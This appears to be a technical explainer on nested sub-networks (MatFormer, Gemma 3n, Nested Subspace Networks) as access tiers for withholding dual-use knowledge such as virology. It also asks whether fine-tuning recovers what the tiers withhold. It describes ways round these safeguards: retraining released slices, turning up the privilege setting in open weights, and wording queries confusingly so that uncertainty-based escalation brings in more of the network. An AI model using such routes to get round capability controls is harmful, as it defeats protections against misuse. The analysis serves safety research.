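# Nested sub-networks as access tiers, and whether fine-tuning recovers what they withhold

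## What are nested sub-networks, and why use them as access tiers?

A nested sub-network, or slice, is a subset of a larger neural network's parameters that works on its own as a smaller network. The parameters outside the slice are called the remainder. One training run can produce several such networks of different sizes, which saves money. In 2026 several research groups proposed also using them as access tiers. A developer would give the general public a smaller network that can do less, and give vetted users the whole network.

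Whether nested sub-networks work as access tiers depends on who holds the parameters. A company that runs the model on its own computers decides how much of the network to use for each request. Once the parameters are public, anyone can train them further, which may bring back what the developer left out.

### Parameters, layers and loss

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Most of them set how strongly one unit of the network (a "neuron") acts on another. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer passes its results to the next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of an image network, whose first layers detect edges and simple shapes and whose deeper layers combine these into faces or objects.

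Most large language models, the networks behind chatbots, use the transformer design, which processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words). Each layer has two main parts. Attention lets the calculation for one token draw on other tokens. The feed-forward block, or MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, then works on each token separately. It expands the list of numbers representing the token, applies a simple non-linear function, and shrinks the list back. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Matryoshka Language Model Suites*, describe a 500-million-parameter model with 24 layers, in which the MLP block expands the list from 1,024 entries to 4,096.

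Training sets a model's weights by having it predict the next token of a text and then shifting the weights in the direction that would have improved the prediction. The loss measures the error in each prediction. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually follows, so a probability of one half gives a loss of one bit and a probability of one eighth gives a loss of three. Researchers often take low loss on virology papers as a sign that a model has learned virology, but the sign is imperfect because predicting a paper and helping someone in a laboratory are different tasks.

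Pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, changing its weights by the same procedure but usually on far less data. A company might fine-tune a general model to read radiological images.

### The dual-use problem

Some of the knowledge about viruses that vaccine researchers need could also help an attacker design a pathogen. Knowledge of software flaws can help people patch a system or break into it. This is the dual-use problem. Withholding the knowledge from everyone would address it, but would also give up the benefits.

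Developers mostly deal with dual-use knowledge by training a model to refuse harmful requests and by screening its inputs and outputs. Anthropic's post *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* acknowledges that both methods leave the knowledge in the weights, where a determined user may get at it with a prompt that slips past the defences. These methods mask the capability. Removing it would mean taking the knowledge out of the computation altogether.

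A developer can come close to removing a capability by data filtering, which means training a model from scratch without the texts that teach it. But each filtered training run produces one model with a fixed set of capabilities, so a biosecurity laboratory and the general public would need separate models. With four sensitive domains, each allowed or withheld, there are 2⁴ = 16 possible combinations, and each needs its own model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system at hundreds of millions of dollars, so developing sixteen would cost billions, not counting the cost of running them. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, the research behind Anthropic's post, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) still treat separately trained models as the gold standard, and try to approximate them for the cost of one run.

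### Least privilege

The idea of giving different users different amounts of a system is much older than language models. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder listed least privilege among their design principles, meaning that a user or program should have only the permissions its job requires. Their example was the military rule of "need-to-know". They also describe an airline whose reservation agents can book and cancel seats but cannot print the passenger list. Least privilege mainly limits the damage from an error or abuse, and it also leaves fewer places to look when something goes wrong.

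*No More, No Less* (Rauba, Seputis and colleagues, 2026) argues that deployed language models almost never follow this principle, because they use the same weights for every request. *Capability-Gated Language Models* (Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata, 2026) describes the same gap, noting that today's safeguards differ between users only outside the weights, for instance in filter settings. Both papers argue for putting this control in the weights themselves.

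For that they need a definition of "access" that makes sense within a neural network, and Rauba and colleagues choose the internal computation that a request can reach. Their control is rank. A layer stores its weights in matrices, and one can write such a matrix as a sum of simple components:

W(g) = b₁a₁ + b₂a₂ + … + b_g a_g

Each bᵢ is a column of numbers and each aᵢ is a row. The rank is the number of independent components, and the privilege level g is the number of components the developer switches on. The whole network runs when g is at its maximum. At a lower level, the layer drops the later components and can produce a narrower range of results, whatever the prompt. The levels nest because the network can compute anything at level 11 that it can compute at level 10, by setting the extra component to zero.

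This limits how much a layer can compute, which is a firmer limit than a refusal. But the mathematics doesn't determine which abilities disappear first as g falls, and that order matters a lot to a developer worried about pathogens.

### Grading by strength or by domain

With nested networks of this sort, users in lower tiers get a smaller slice that is weaker at more or less everything. Godey and Artzi trained one network of 3 billion parameters with a slice of 1.5 billion inside it and one of 500 million inside that. Each slice has its own output layer and can run as a separate model. Across seven standard multiple-choice tests, the smallest averages 46.5%, the middle one 52.2% and the whole network 53.3%. Their aim was efficiency, and training the suite took 36% less computing than training three separate models. The three would be unevenly spaced as access tiers, because holding users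 to the middle slice would withhold half of the parameters but only about one point of accuracy.

Access can also be graded by domain, so that a slice might lack virology but keep everything else. Roland and colleagues add a small module for each sensitive domain to every MLP block, and train the network so that knowledge of a domain collects in its own modules. Switching off the virology modules then removes most of the network's virology knowledge. Each combination of active modules is still a nested sub-network, because it uses a subset of the full network's parameters, but the combinations do not form a single order from weakest to strongest. For example, a security firm can have the cybersecurity modules without the virology ones.

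The need-to-know principle favours grading by domain. A law student needs a model that is good at law and has no use for advanced virology, but grading by strength weakens the model in both. However, grading by domain requires the developer to name the dangerous subjects in advance and sort the training texts accordingly. Anthropic also concedes that some dual-use abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly. Grading by strength also weakens the model in dangerous subjects that nobody thought to list. The distinction between the two kinds of grading is not perfectly sharp, since Rauba and colleagues report rank settings that suppress a chosen capability with limited loss elsewhere.

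A model that never trained on a subject usually still has some ability in it. Roland and colleagues measure this ability with a compute ratio, the fraction of a reference model's training compute that would reach the same loss. In an experiment on children's stories, a model trained without one category of story still had a ratio of 0.65 on that category, presumably because most of what it takes to predict a story is common to all stories. The sensible target for a restricted tier is therefore the score of a model that never trained on the subject.

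### Three situations

What a user can do about a restriction depends on what the user holds.

| Situation | What the user holds | What the user can change | What the developer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) The developer hosts the model | Query access: inputs and outputs only | The wording of the queries | All the weights, and the choice of tier for each request |
| (b) The developer publishes a slice and withholds the remainder | A permanent copy of the slice | Every weight in the slice, and any new parameters the user adds | The remainder |
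| (c) The developer publishes all the weights, with the stronger tier locked | A permanent copy of everything except the key | Every weight, and the code that runs them | The secret key |

Rauba and colleagues assume situation (a), where the user cannot fine-tune the model. Fine-tuning requires calculating how the loss depends on the weights and then changing them, but a query returns only an answer. Some companies do let customers fine-tune a hosted model, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists this as a separate level of access, which the developer can grant or refuse. Granting it is risky because, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, several demonstrations of tampering used such services. Situation (a) also ends if someone steals the weights.

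In (b) and (c), the user's weights are open, so anyone can download, run and retrain them. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a developer who releases weights this way gives up the ability to gate access, monitor use and roll the release back. The developer can still publish the rest of the model later, but cannot recall a slice it has already published.

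The lock in (c) has to hold even when the user has all the weights. Publishing all the weights of a rank-based network would also give the user control of the privilege setting, g, which they could turn up to the maximum. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about the method of Rauba and colleagues, and proposes a secret key instead. The published weights run as an ordinary, weaker model unless the user has the key, which specifies how to rearrange about 5% of the parameters to get the stronger tier.

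Fine-tuning is the central threat in both of these situations because the user has everything it requires. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can at best make the job burdensome. Saltzer and Schroeder used the term "work factor" for the effort needed to get round a mechanism, compared with the resources of the likely attacker. They calculated that there are 456,976 possible four-letter passwords, which would take someone typing at a terminal a long time to try, but would take a machine that tries a million a second less than half a second. For open weights, the work factor depends on the examples, computing power and expertise that fine-tuning requires. Tse and colleagues expect the risk from the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced attackers, because these models will be expensive to run and retrain.

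### Elicitation and relearning

Recovery is a rise in a restricted capability after fine-tuning. It can happen through elicitation, which brings out an ability the weights already store, or through relearning, which teaches the ability again from new data. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) explains that the two are hard to tell apart because a hidden ability and an absent one can produce the same test score before fine-tuning, and in both cases the score can improve with more data. The difference matters because a handful of examples may be enough to surface a hidden ability, whereas an attacker who has to teach the ability must first obtain the information. Donoway and colleagues propose measuring, in bits, how much predictive information training moves from the examples into the weights, though this paper develops the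 measure through theory and toy models.

The speed of recovery is, on its own, weak evidence of whether knowledge was removed from a model. If a model regains its knowledge of virology after 500 training steps, we need a baseline to judge whether that is fast. Deeb and Roger (2024) argue in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that no reliable baseline exists, and that some defences deliberately slow fine-tuning down.

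Their own test used facts that can't be guessed from one another, such as the years of twentieth-century events. They applied unlearning, which is training meant to make a model stop showing what it has learned, to the whole set of facts. Then they retrained the model on four fifths of the set and tested it on the rest. The retraining data did not contain those answers, so any that the model recovered must still have been in its weights. Retraining on only 628 questions restored at least 88% of the original accuracy for knowledge from pre-training.

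The method suits facts better than skills, since practice on one problem can teach a model to solve the next. Deeb and Roger had to filter skill-based questions out of one of their datasets. For a skill, it is more useful to compare the restricted model with one that never saw the relevant texts. Roland and colleagues fine-tune both models on the same 512 passages from the restricted domain. If the restricted model gains no more than the other, it probably had no hidden ability to recover.

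In situation (c), the stronger tier is certainly present in the published weights, so the first worry is that someone could elicit it without the key. In (b), the rest of the network is absent, and whatever it alone stored has to be relearned. But a slice that trained as part of a larger network may have absorbed more than its test scores show. A developer who wants to publish one needs to test it with questions on independent facts, to find what it already holds, and to compare it with a separately trained model of the same size, to find how much less training it needs to learn the rest.

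## How is one network trained so that the smaller ones inside it work?

The usual method is joint training, in which the developer also runs the smaller networks during training and adjusts the shared weights so that every size predicts well. Simply cutting down a finished network does not produce a good slice, because each neuron adds up the results of all the neurons in the layer before it, and training tunes its weights to that complete sum. If half of a layer is removed, the sums in the next layer come out wrong, and the errors grow from layer to layer.

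### Why cutting down an ordinary network fails

The weights of an ordinary network don't indicate where to cut it. *Deep Hierarchical Learning with Nested Sub-Space Networks for Large Language Models* (Rauba and van der Schaar, 2025) measured the size of the weights at each position in a language model's MLP blocks and found them about equally large throughout, so keeping the first half of a block is no better than keeping a random half.

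They also used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, to measure how much cutting reduces accuracy. A classifier trained only at full size labelled 87% of the test images correctly, but the smaller versions cut from it averaged 48%. When they trained the full classifier together with one smaller version at each step, the full one reached 88% and the smaller ones averaged 79%. Joint training did not lower the full classifier's accuracy here, but this was an easy case because a separate image network had already done most of the recognition.

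### Slimmable and once-for-all networks

Joint training of this kind began with image recognition on phones. In *Slimmable Neural Networks*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2018) noted that the same network took 24 milliseconds on one phone and 1,507 on another. They wanted a single network that could run at several widths, such as a quarter, a half, three quarters or all of the channels (the equivalent of neurons) in each layer. At each training step, they ran every width on the same images, added up the losses, and adjusted the shared weights to reduce the total.

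In "Slimmable Neural Networks", the first attempt to train one network to run at several widths scored about 0.1% on a test with 1,000 classes, no better than guessing. The paper attributes this to batch normalisation, which rescales each channel using an average and a spread recorded during training. Both depend on how many channels feed into the one being rescaled, so a single shared record suited none of the widths. Keeping a separate record for each width solved the problem and usually added less than 1% to the number of parameters. With this change, a slimmable version of ResNet-50, a common image network, had an error rate of 24.0% at full width, against 23.9% for one trained alone. At quarter width, its error rate was 35.0%, against 36.2% for a separately trained network.

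Yu and colleagues also tried training a small network, freezing it, and then training extra parameters around it. Accuracy rose only from 60.3% to 61.0%, while a separate network of the larger size reached 65.4%. They attributed the small gain to the frozen weights, which could not adapt to the new ones. Someone retraining a published slice would not have to freeze its weights.

*Once-for-All* (Cai, Gan and colleagues, 2019) varied the network's depth and the size of its image filters as well as its width. This gave about 2 × 10¹⁹ possible sub-networks, all sharing 7.7 million parameters. That was too many to run at every step, and training a few random ones from the start greatly reduced accuracy because the sub-networks interfered with one another. Cai and colleagues therefore trained the largest network first and gradually added smaller ones, starting each from the channels with the largest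 weights. They also used distillation, which trains a smaller network to match both the correct answers and a larger network's probabilities.

### MatFormer and Gemma 3n

Devvrit, Kudugunta and colleagues (2023), in *MatFormer*, applied nesting to transformers. They nested the feed-forward (MLP) block, which accounts for around 60% of a language model's size and computing cost. Slice i keeps only the first mᵢ neurons of each block:

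Tᵢ(x) = σ(x · W₁[0:mᵢ]ᵀ) · W₂[0:mᵢ]

Here x is the list of numbers representing a token, σ is the non-linear function, and W₁ and W₂ are the expanding and shrinking matrices, each with one row per neuron. The notation [0:mᵢ] means the first mᵢ rows. All the slices share the full attention parts and the full input and output layers.

There are four sizes, which keep an eighth, a quarter, a half or all of the neurons. In a block of 4,096 neurons, these would be the first 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096. At each training step, the developer picks one size at random, runs only that slice of the network, and adjusts only that slice's weights. The first eighth of the neurons therefore trains at every step and has to work in all four sizes, while the last half trains at about one step in four. Training this way orders the neurons by importance.

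After training, a developer can also choose a different width for each layer, which Devvrit and colleagues call Mix'n'Match. With four widths and 24 layers, there would be 4²⁴ combinations, or about 280 trillion. These mixed networks are never run during training, but the performance of those that Devvrit and colleagues tested fell roughly on the line between the trained sizes. The best had similar widths throughout, increasing gradually towards the deeper layers. From a model with 850 million parameters, they could extract networks of any size down to 582 million. Access tiers built this way could therefore differ only slightly in size.

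Google used this design in Gemma 3n, a family of open-weight models for phones and laptops. Sanseviero and Ballantyne (2025), in *Introducing Gemma 3n*, explain that Google trained the smaller model, E2B, inside the larger one, E4B. Google's *Gemma 3n model overview* confirms that E4B contains E2B's parameters. The names refer to the roughly 2 and 4 billion "effective" parameters that must sit in a device's fastest memory, out of totals of about 5 and 8 billion. A developer can make an intermediate model by setting each layer's feed-forward width between 8,192 and 16,384 and skipping some layers. The later Gemma 4 also has models called E2B and E4B, but Google explains those names by the models' large lookup tables, so the names alone don't show that one model is nested in the other.

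The gap between the two Gemma 3n models depends on the test. In Google's model card, E2B scores 60.1% and E4B 64.9% on MMLU, a broad exam of academic subjects. On TriviaQA, which tests recall of facts, the scores are 60.8% and 70.2%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard four-option science questions, both models score close to chance, with E2B marginally ahead. Google published both models, so nesting does not withhold anything in this case.

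### What nesting costs

Devvrit and colleagues found that their slices had lower loss than separately trained models of the same sizes, but they gave the nested network as much training as all the separate models combined. In *ShellElastic*, Jin, Kang and colleagues (2026) compared nested networks with separate models under two budgets. They trained five sizes, from 675 million to 1.69 billion parameters, and measured the loss on held-out text in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

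| Training method | Smallest | Second | Third | Fourth | Full size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five separate models, each with a full run | 2.912 | 2.859 | 2.821 | 2.793 | 2.767 |
| Five separate models sharing the steps of one run | 3.037 | 2.998 | 2.970 | 2.956 | 2.924 |
| MatFormer, one run | 2.914 | 2.872 | 2.849 | 2.839 | 2.838 |
| ShellElastic, one run | 2.914 | 2.866 | 2.835 | 2.813 | 2.796 |

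For the same number of training steps, nesting gives clearly better models than separate training. Five full separate runs give better models still, but they take five times as many steps. With MatFormer, the loss of quality is almost entirely in the larger sizes: the smallest slice is only 0.002 nats worse than a separate model, while the full network is 0.071 worse. If these were access tiers, the loss would mostly affect trusted users, who would get the larger sizes. MatFormer's two largest sizes are also nearly identical, so a tier boundary between them would withhold almost nothing. Each figure comes from a single run, but MatFormer's top two sizes are also within 0.002 nats of each other in the same paper's smaller experiments, which are averaged over three runs.

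Jin and colleagues suggest that the outermost parameters do poorly because they train at only one step in five. Their own design trains all five sizes at every step. It keeps computation low by arranging the weights so that the inner part of the network takes no input from the outer parts. One pass through the full network then produces the exact results for every size. With this design, the gap at full size shrinks to 0.029 nats.

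### Matryoshka suites

Godey and Artzi also run every size at every training step, but they nest their models mainly by stacking layers. Their 500-million-parameter model is a complete transformer with 24 layers. The 1.5-billion-parameter model adds 10 wider layers on top of those, and the 3-billion-parameter model adds 5 even wider layers on top of that.

The 24 layers of the smallest model end with a list of 1,024 numbers for each token, which its own output layer turns into a prediction. The next layers need a list of 2,304. The network fills the gap with 1,280 fresh numbers, which it looks up for the token as it would at the start of any transformer. The results of a transformer are usually much larger than these fresh numbers, which would make training unstable, so the network first rescales them:

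õ = o · ‖e‖ / ‖o‖

Here o is the smaller model's result, e is the list of fresh numbers, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a list treated as a vector. Joining õ and e gives the 2,304 numbers that the ten middle layers process. The same procedure then adds another 2,048 numbers, so the last five layers process 4,352.

Since one pass produces a prediction at each of the three exits, the full model can teach the smaller ones at almost no extra cost. The loss for a smaller model combines two parts:

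L = 0.7 × L(text) + 0.3 × L(full model)

The first part is the ordinary loss. The second is the distillation loss, which compares the smaller model's probabilities with the full model's across the whole vocabulary. Suppose the full model gives "Canberra" a probability of 80% and "Sydney" 15%. The text contains only one of the two, but distillation also teaches the smaller model that the other was plausible. Training treats the full model's probabilities as fixed targets, so the distillation loss moves the smaller model's probabilities towards them, not the reverse.

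The nested suite has 3.2 billion parameters, while separate models of the three sizes would have 5.2 billion in total. This difference is the main source of the 36% saving in training compute. When Godey and Artzi trained separate models on the same 35 billion tokens, the separate models averaged 47.0%, 52.4% and 53.5% on the seven tests, at most half a point above the nested ones. When they limited the separate models to the same compute as the nested suite, the nested models scored 0.4 to 1.9 points higher.

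They also tested a smaller suite with and without distillation, and measured perplexity. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Distillation lowered the smallest model's perplexity from 26.62 to 26.16 but raised the largest model's from 15.46 to 15.62. Jin and colleagues saw the same pattern when they added distillation to their design: the smallest slice improved by up to 0.034 nats and the full network got worse by up to 0.008. This tradeoff is reasonable for a company that wants a good small model, but it works against access tiers because it moves some of the full model's ability into the slice that everyone gets.

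MatFormer slices can also run alone, but each keeps all of the attention parts, so a smaller slice needs as much memory for each token of a long text as a larger one. Godey and Artzi calculate that every slice of a 3-billion-parameter MatFormer would need 280 kilobytes per token, compared with 96 for their own smallest model.

### Nested Subspace Networks

Rauba and van der Schaar leave the number of neurons alone and reduce the rank of the weight matrices. They replace a matrix W, which turns a list of d_in numbers into a list of d_out numbers, with a product BA. The matrix A has R rows and B has R columns, where R is the maximum rank. At level g the layer uses only the first g columns of B and the first g rows of A, which gives the same sum of components as before:

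W(g) = B_g A_g = b₁a₁ + b₂a₂ + … + b_g a_g

The layer's input and output vectors keep their usual lengths at every level, so the rest of the network needs no changes. This makes the method easy to apply to an already trained model.

The two thin matrices require less computation than the original matrix only when their rank, g, is low enough. The original requires d_in × d_out multiplications per token, and the thin matrices require g × (d_in + d_out). For a matrix that expands 1,024 numbers to 4,096, the break-even rank is about 819.

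**A worked example.** Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs, whose matrix is the sum of two rank-one parts:

| W | = | b₁a₁ | + | b₂a₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3  1 | | 2  2 | | 1  −1 |
| 1  3 | | 2  2 | | −1  1 |

Here b₁ = (2, 2), a₁ = (1, 1), b₂ = (1, −1) and a₂ = (1, −1). Let the input be x = (2, 1).

- At rank 1, a₁x = 2 + 1 = 3, so the output is 3 × (2, 2) = (6, 6).
- At rank 2, a₂x = 2 − 1 = 1, which adds 1 × (1, −1), so the output is (7, 5). Multiplying x by W directly gives the same answer.

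At rank 1 the layer's output is always a multiple of (2, 2), so its two numbers are equal. At rank 2 the layer can produce any pair of numbers.

**Why the levels nest.** The example generalises. For any input x,

W(g)x = b₁(a₁x) + b₂(a₂x) + … + b_g(a_gx)

and each aᵢx is a single number. The output is therefore a weighted sum of the columns b₁ to b_g. Any such sum is also a weighted sum of b₁ to b_{g+1}, with a weight of zero on the last column. It remains to show that the layer can actually produce those weights at level g + 1. It can if the rows a₁ to a_{g+1} are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a combination of the others, because then some input gives any list of weights we choose. So everything the layer can output at level g, it can also output at level g + 1. Rauba and van der Schaar add that the independence condition almost never fails in practice.

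The order of the parts has to be trained, because the proof holds for any B and A, including ones that make the lower levels useless. The matrix W in the example is also the sum of two other parts, with b₁ = (3, 1), a₁ = (1, 0), b₂ = (1, 3) and a₂ = (0, 1). At rank 2 this version still gives the right answer, (7, 5), but at rank 1 it gives (6, 2), which is much further off than the first version's (6, 6). Both versions have the same loss at full rank, so training only at full rank cannot distinguish between them.

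Zaccone, Laskaridis and colleagues (2026), in *FlexRank*, proved a general form of this for linear models, which consist of a single matrix. Infinitely many pairs of B and A reproduce the full matrix exactly, but the pairs that also contain the best possible smaller matrix have measure zero, so training at full rank alone has probability zero of finding one. Training every possible subset of the components doesn't work in general either, because subsets of the same size compete. Minimising the average error over the nested levels (the first component, the first two, and so on) does produce the best possible matrix at every level.

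Rauba and van der Schaar start from an existing model and get their first B and A from singular value decomposition, a standard procedure that splits any matrix into perpendicular rank-one parts and sorts them by size. The first version in the worked example is such a split, with parts of size 4 and 2. Keeping the first g parts gives the rank-g matrix closest to the original in squared error, so at the start of training the layer is as close to the original weights as its maximum rank allows.

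This is still not enough for a deep network, because finding the best approximation of each matrix separately doesn't account for how errors pass through later layers. Zaccone and colleagues found that language models cut down this way, without further training, got sharply worse once they had lost 20% of their parameters.

**The training loss.** Each training step runs the network twice on the same examples, once at full rank R and once at a lower rank r drawn at random. The total loss is

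L_total = e^(−s_R) L(R) + s_R + e^(−s_r) L(r) + s_r

where L(R) and L(r) are the ordinary losses at the two ranks. The numbers s_R and s_r are adjustable, and training sets them along with the weights. They are there because low ranks have higher losses, which would otherwise dominate. For a fixed loss L, the expression e^(−s)L + s is smallest when e^(−s) = 1/L. If the loss is 0.5 at full rank and 2 at the lower rank, the multipliers settle at 2 and 0.5, and a 1% improvement at either rank then counts the same. The extra "+ s" stops training from shrinking the total simply by driving the multipliers to zero. A step costs at most about twice as much as a step of ordinary training, provided the maximum rank is no higher than the break-even point.

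Ranks that never appear in training also work. In the CIFAR-10 experiment they averaged 81%, compared with 57% when the network was trained only at full rank. Each level adds only one component to the level below, so performance changes gradually as long as the later components are small. In a trained language model, Rauba and van der Schaar found that the lengths of A's rows fell from 2.2–3.9 for the first row to 1.2–1.6 for the last. They attribute this order to the design and its training, though singular value decomposition had already sorted the components before training.

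Their main result for language models comes from Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. They converted its MLP blocks and fine-tuned it to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or is unrelated. Halving the computing needed to run the model lowered its accuracy by about 5 percentage points. Accuracy fell just as smoothly in three other models. However, this is a single task with three possible answers, and it uses little of a language model's knowledge, so the result is weak evidence about how much virology or programming ability would remain after the same cut.

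### Built for cheaper inference

All three designs aim to make inference, the running of a trained model, more efficient. Google says it used nesting in Gemma 3n to reduce computation, response time and energy use. Rauba and van der Schaar suggest using a low rank for easy questions or when a phone's battery is low, and a high rank for medical diagnosis. In their design the choice of rank depends on the request. A later paper made rank a privilege level for users.

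Godey and Artzi use their smallest model to speed up the largest through speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and a large one checks them all at once. Their nested pair generated text up to 26% faster than a separately trained pair. Other work saves memory and training time. In *Nemotron Elastic*, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2025) turned a 12-billion-parameter reasoning model into one that also contains versions with 9 and 6 billion parameters. *Star Elastic* (2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model that contains versions with 23 and 12 billion. The nested model takes up 58.9 gigabytes, compared with 126.1 for three separate models.

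A slice made for efficiency would ideally lose nothing, whereas an access tier has to lose particular abilities. Even so, a cut made for efficiency can weaken some abilities much more than others. Zaccone and colleagues cut the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, an open model from Meta, to 60% of its size and fine-tuned the slice lightly on mathematics and on programming. The slice scored 23.8% in mathematics, compared with 40.5% for the full-size version of the same nested network, and 6.7% in programming, compared with 33.8%, although nothing in the training had singled out programming.

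## Can a hosted model hold less-trusted users to a smaller slice?

A company that hosts a model can confine a user to a slice of it, because the company sets the privilege level on its own computers and the user sends only text. It is much less clear that the confined user loses access to the model's dangerous abilities. Rauba and colleagues made the fullest attempt to build such a system, but they used models of roughly half a billion to 1 billion parameters and harmless tasks, such as chemistry exam questions.

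They expect that when a prompt gets past a company's filters, a weaker network will answer it, so the attacker will gain less.

### Signals, rule and mechanism

Rauba and colleagues define a request's privilege as the internal computation it can reach, and they divide the control of privilege among three components. A monitor gathers signals about the request, an allocator uses a rule to turn those signals into a privilege level g, and an enforcer makes the network run at that level. The signals could include the user's location or past behaviour, though the experiments use only the prompt. The enforcer keeps the first g components of the chosen weight matrices, as in the Nested Subspace Networks of Rauba and van der Schaar. They call a language model built this way a Nested Least-Privilege Network. Because the rule is separate from the enforcer, a company can change it without retraining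 the model.

OpenAI already does all three jobs with whole models. Its *Cybersecurity checks* explains that customers need approval to use its specialist cybersecurity models, and that each approval covers only a particular person or service, project and model. Automated checks can suspend access when a customer's traffic looks suspicious. According to *Strengthening cyber resilience*, OpenAI may also send an unsafe-looking prompt to a less capable model. With a nested network, a company could do the same by changing a rank. It would keep one model in memory instead of several, and could choose among hundreds of levels.

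Rauba and colleagues treat the choice of level as an optimisation problem:

minimise the average of g(x), subject to: the average of U(x, g(x)) ≥ τ

Here x is a request, g(x) is the level the rule assigns to it, U is the model's utility at that level (accuracy, in the experiments), and τ is the utility the company requires. The best rule meets that requirement with the lowest average rank.

The formula has no term for harm. Vanagas and colleagues point out that it assumes a single user and includes no capability to suppress. An access tier needs a limit that a given user can't exceed on any request. Minimising the average doesn't set such a limit, because some requests can still run at full rank when the average is low.

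### Hard problems fail first

To test how lowering the rank affects accuracy, Rauba and colleagues trained three open models on simple true-or-false tasks of adjustable difficulty. The tasks were to judge whether a string of brackets balances, whether one string of letters is longer than another, and whether a string contains a given sequence, such as "aba". The lowest level in the comparison kept one sixteenth of the full rank, which is 56 of 896 components in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-0.5B and 128 of 2,048 in the other two models. The table gives the accuracy at full rank and at this lowest level, averaged over all difficulties.

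| Model | Balanced brackets | Length comparison | Contains substring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 99% → 92% | 99% → 71% | 100% → 78% |
| Pythia-1B | 99% → 87% | 99% → 96% | 100% → 76% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 100% → 98% | 100% → 96% | 100% → 97% |

Accuracy falls mainly on the hard items. With Pythia-1B on the bracket task, accuracy at moderate ranks stays close to perfect on short strings but drops on long, deeply nested ones. The same pattern holds for the three models taken together. Rauba and colleagues welcome this because a company can then serve easy requests at a low level without users noticing.

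The table also shows that rank alone is a poor guide to how much capability is withheld. Cutting the rank to one sixteenth lowers Pythia-1B's score on the substring task by 24 points, but Llama-3.2-1B's by only 3. A company that gave the public one sixteenth of Llama's rank would withhold almost nothing on these tasks. This is partly because the method trains the low ranks on the task along with the full rank.

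### Fixed levels and escalation

Rauba and colleagues then compared rules for choosing the level, with accuracy targets of 80%, 90% and 95%. The fixed rule uses the lowest rank that meets the target on validation examples for every request. The step-wise rule starts each request at the lowest rank, and if the model's uncertainty is above a threshold, it raises the rank by one step and tries again. Uncertainty is one minus the probability of the model's most likely answer, so if that answer is "true" with a probability of 0.7, the uncertainty is 0.3. A "jump" version goes straight from the lowest rank to the highest when the uncertainty is above the threshold.

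The next table gives the average rank and accuracy over the three targets.

| Model and task | Fixed | Step-wise | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, brackets | 469 (91%) | 240 (90%) | 315 (90%) |
| Pythia-1B, substring | 597 (92%) | 291 (89%) | 859 (90%) |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, length | 485 (92%) | 223 (90%) | 385 (90%) |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, substring | 299 (93%) | 178 (90%) | 353 (90%) |

In these four cases the step-wise rule uses 46% to 60% of the fixed rule's rank. Its accuracy is also one to three points lower, so part of the reduction in rank comes from accepting slightly worse performance. At the 80% target most rules settle near the lowest rank, and they differ more at 90% and 95%. With Llama-3.2-1B the rules barely differ, because its lowest rank already meets every target.

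Escalation takes extra computing because an uncertain request goes through the network several times. The jump rule needs at most two passes but uses more rank. Its average rank of 859 on Pythia's substring task implies that about 38% of the prompts ran at full rank.

Escalation by difficulty works in the wrong direction for a company worried about misuse. If someone asks how to modify a virus and the question is too hard for the small slice, the model's uncertainty is high, so the rule brings in more of the network. An attacker who knew about the rule could also try to raise the uncertainty by wording a question confusingly. OpenAI's routing instead lowers the capability when a request looks risky. Many requests will be both hard and risky, and the optimisation problem gives no guidance about them because it counts only accuracy and rank.

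A ceiling for each user would solve this. The network would run at the ceiling or the level that the rule picks, whichever is lower. The ceiling would then provide all of the security, and escalation would only save rank below it. To decide where to put the ceiling, the company would still need to know which abilities remain at each level.

### Cutting one subject and keeping the rest

Lowering the rank everywhere weakens the whole model, so Rauba and colleagues tried lowering it only in particular places. They converted the MLP blocks of Qwen2.5-0.5B and fine-tuned the model on about 1 billion tokens of general text. Afterward, its perplexity stayed close to the full-rank value across most ranks.

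In each MLP block of this model, the "up" and "gate" matrices expand the list of numbers for a token, and the "down" matrix shrinks it again. Rauba and colleagues cut one matrix in one block at a time, to ranks between 716 and 44, and measured accuracy on MMLU questions in biology, chemistry, computer science, mathematics and physics. After a standard statistical correction for the many comparisons, most cuts had no detectable effect, but a few lowered accuracy in some subjects and not in others. The down matrix was the most sensitive, and effects became more common at low ranks.

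These results suggest that subjects depend on different parts of the network, but they don't quite establish it. If a cut produces a statistically significant drop in chemistry and a slightly smaller, non-significant drop in physics, the map shows an effect on chemistry alone. Showing that a cut is selective requires testing the difference between the two drops.

The next step was to search for combinations of cuts that suppress chemistry, or chemistry and biology together. The search gave each combination a score:

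score = (mean accuracy on the subjects to keep) − 2 × (mean accuracy on the subjects to suppress) − penalties

The search applies a penalty only when accuracy in a subject meant to be kept falls by more than one percentage point, and the penalty is 100 times the excess. It began with up to 20 promising matrices, added cuts one at a time to a maximum of nine, and kept the eight best combinations at each stage. It then adjusted the ranks in the best combination. Rauba and colleagues found many combinations that lowered accuracy in the targeted subjects. They report no degradation in the other subjects and call their evidence for selective control overwhelming.

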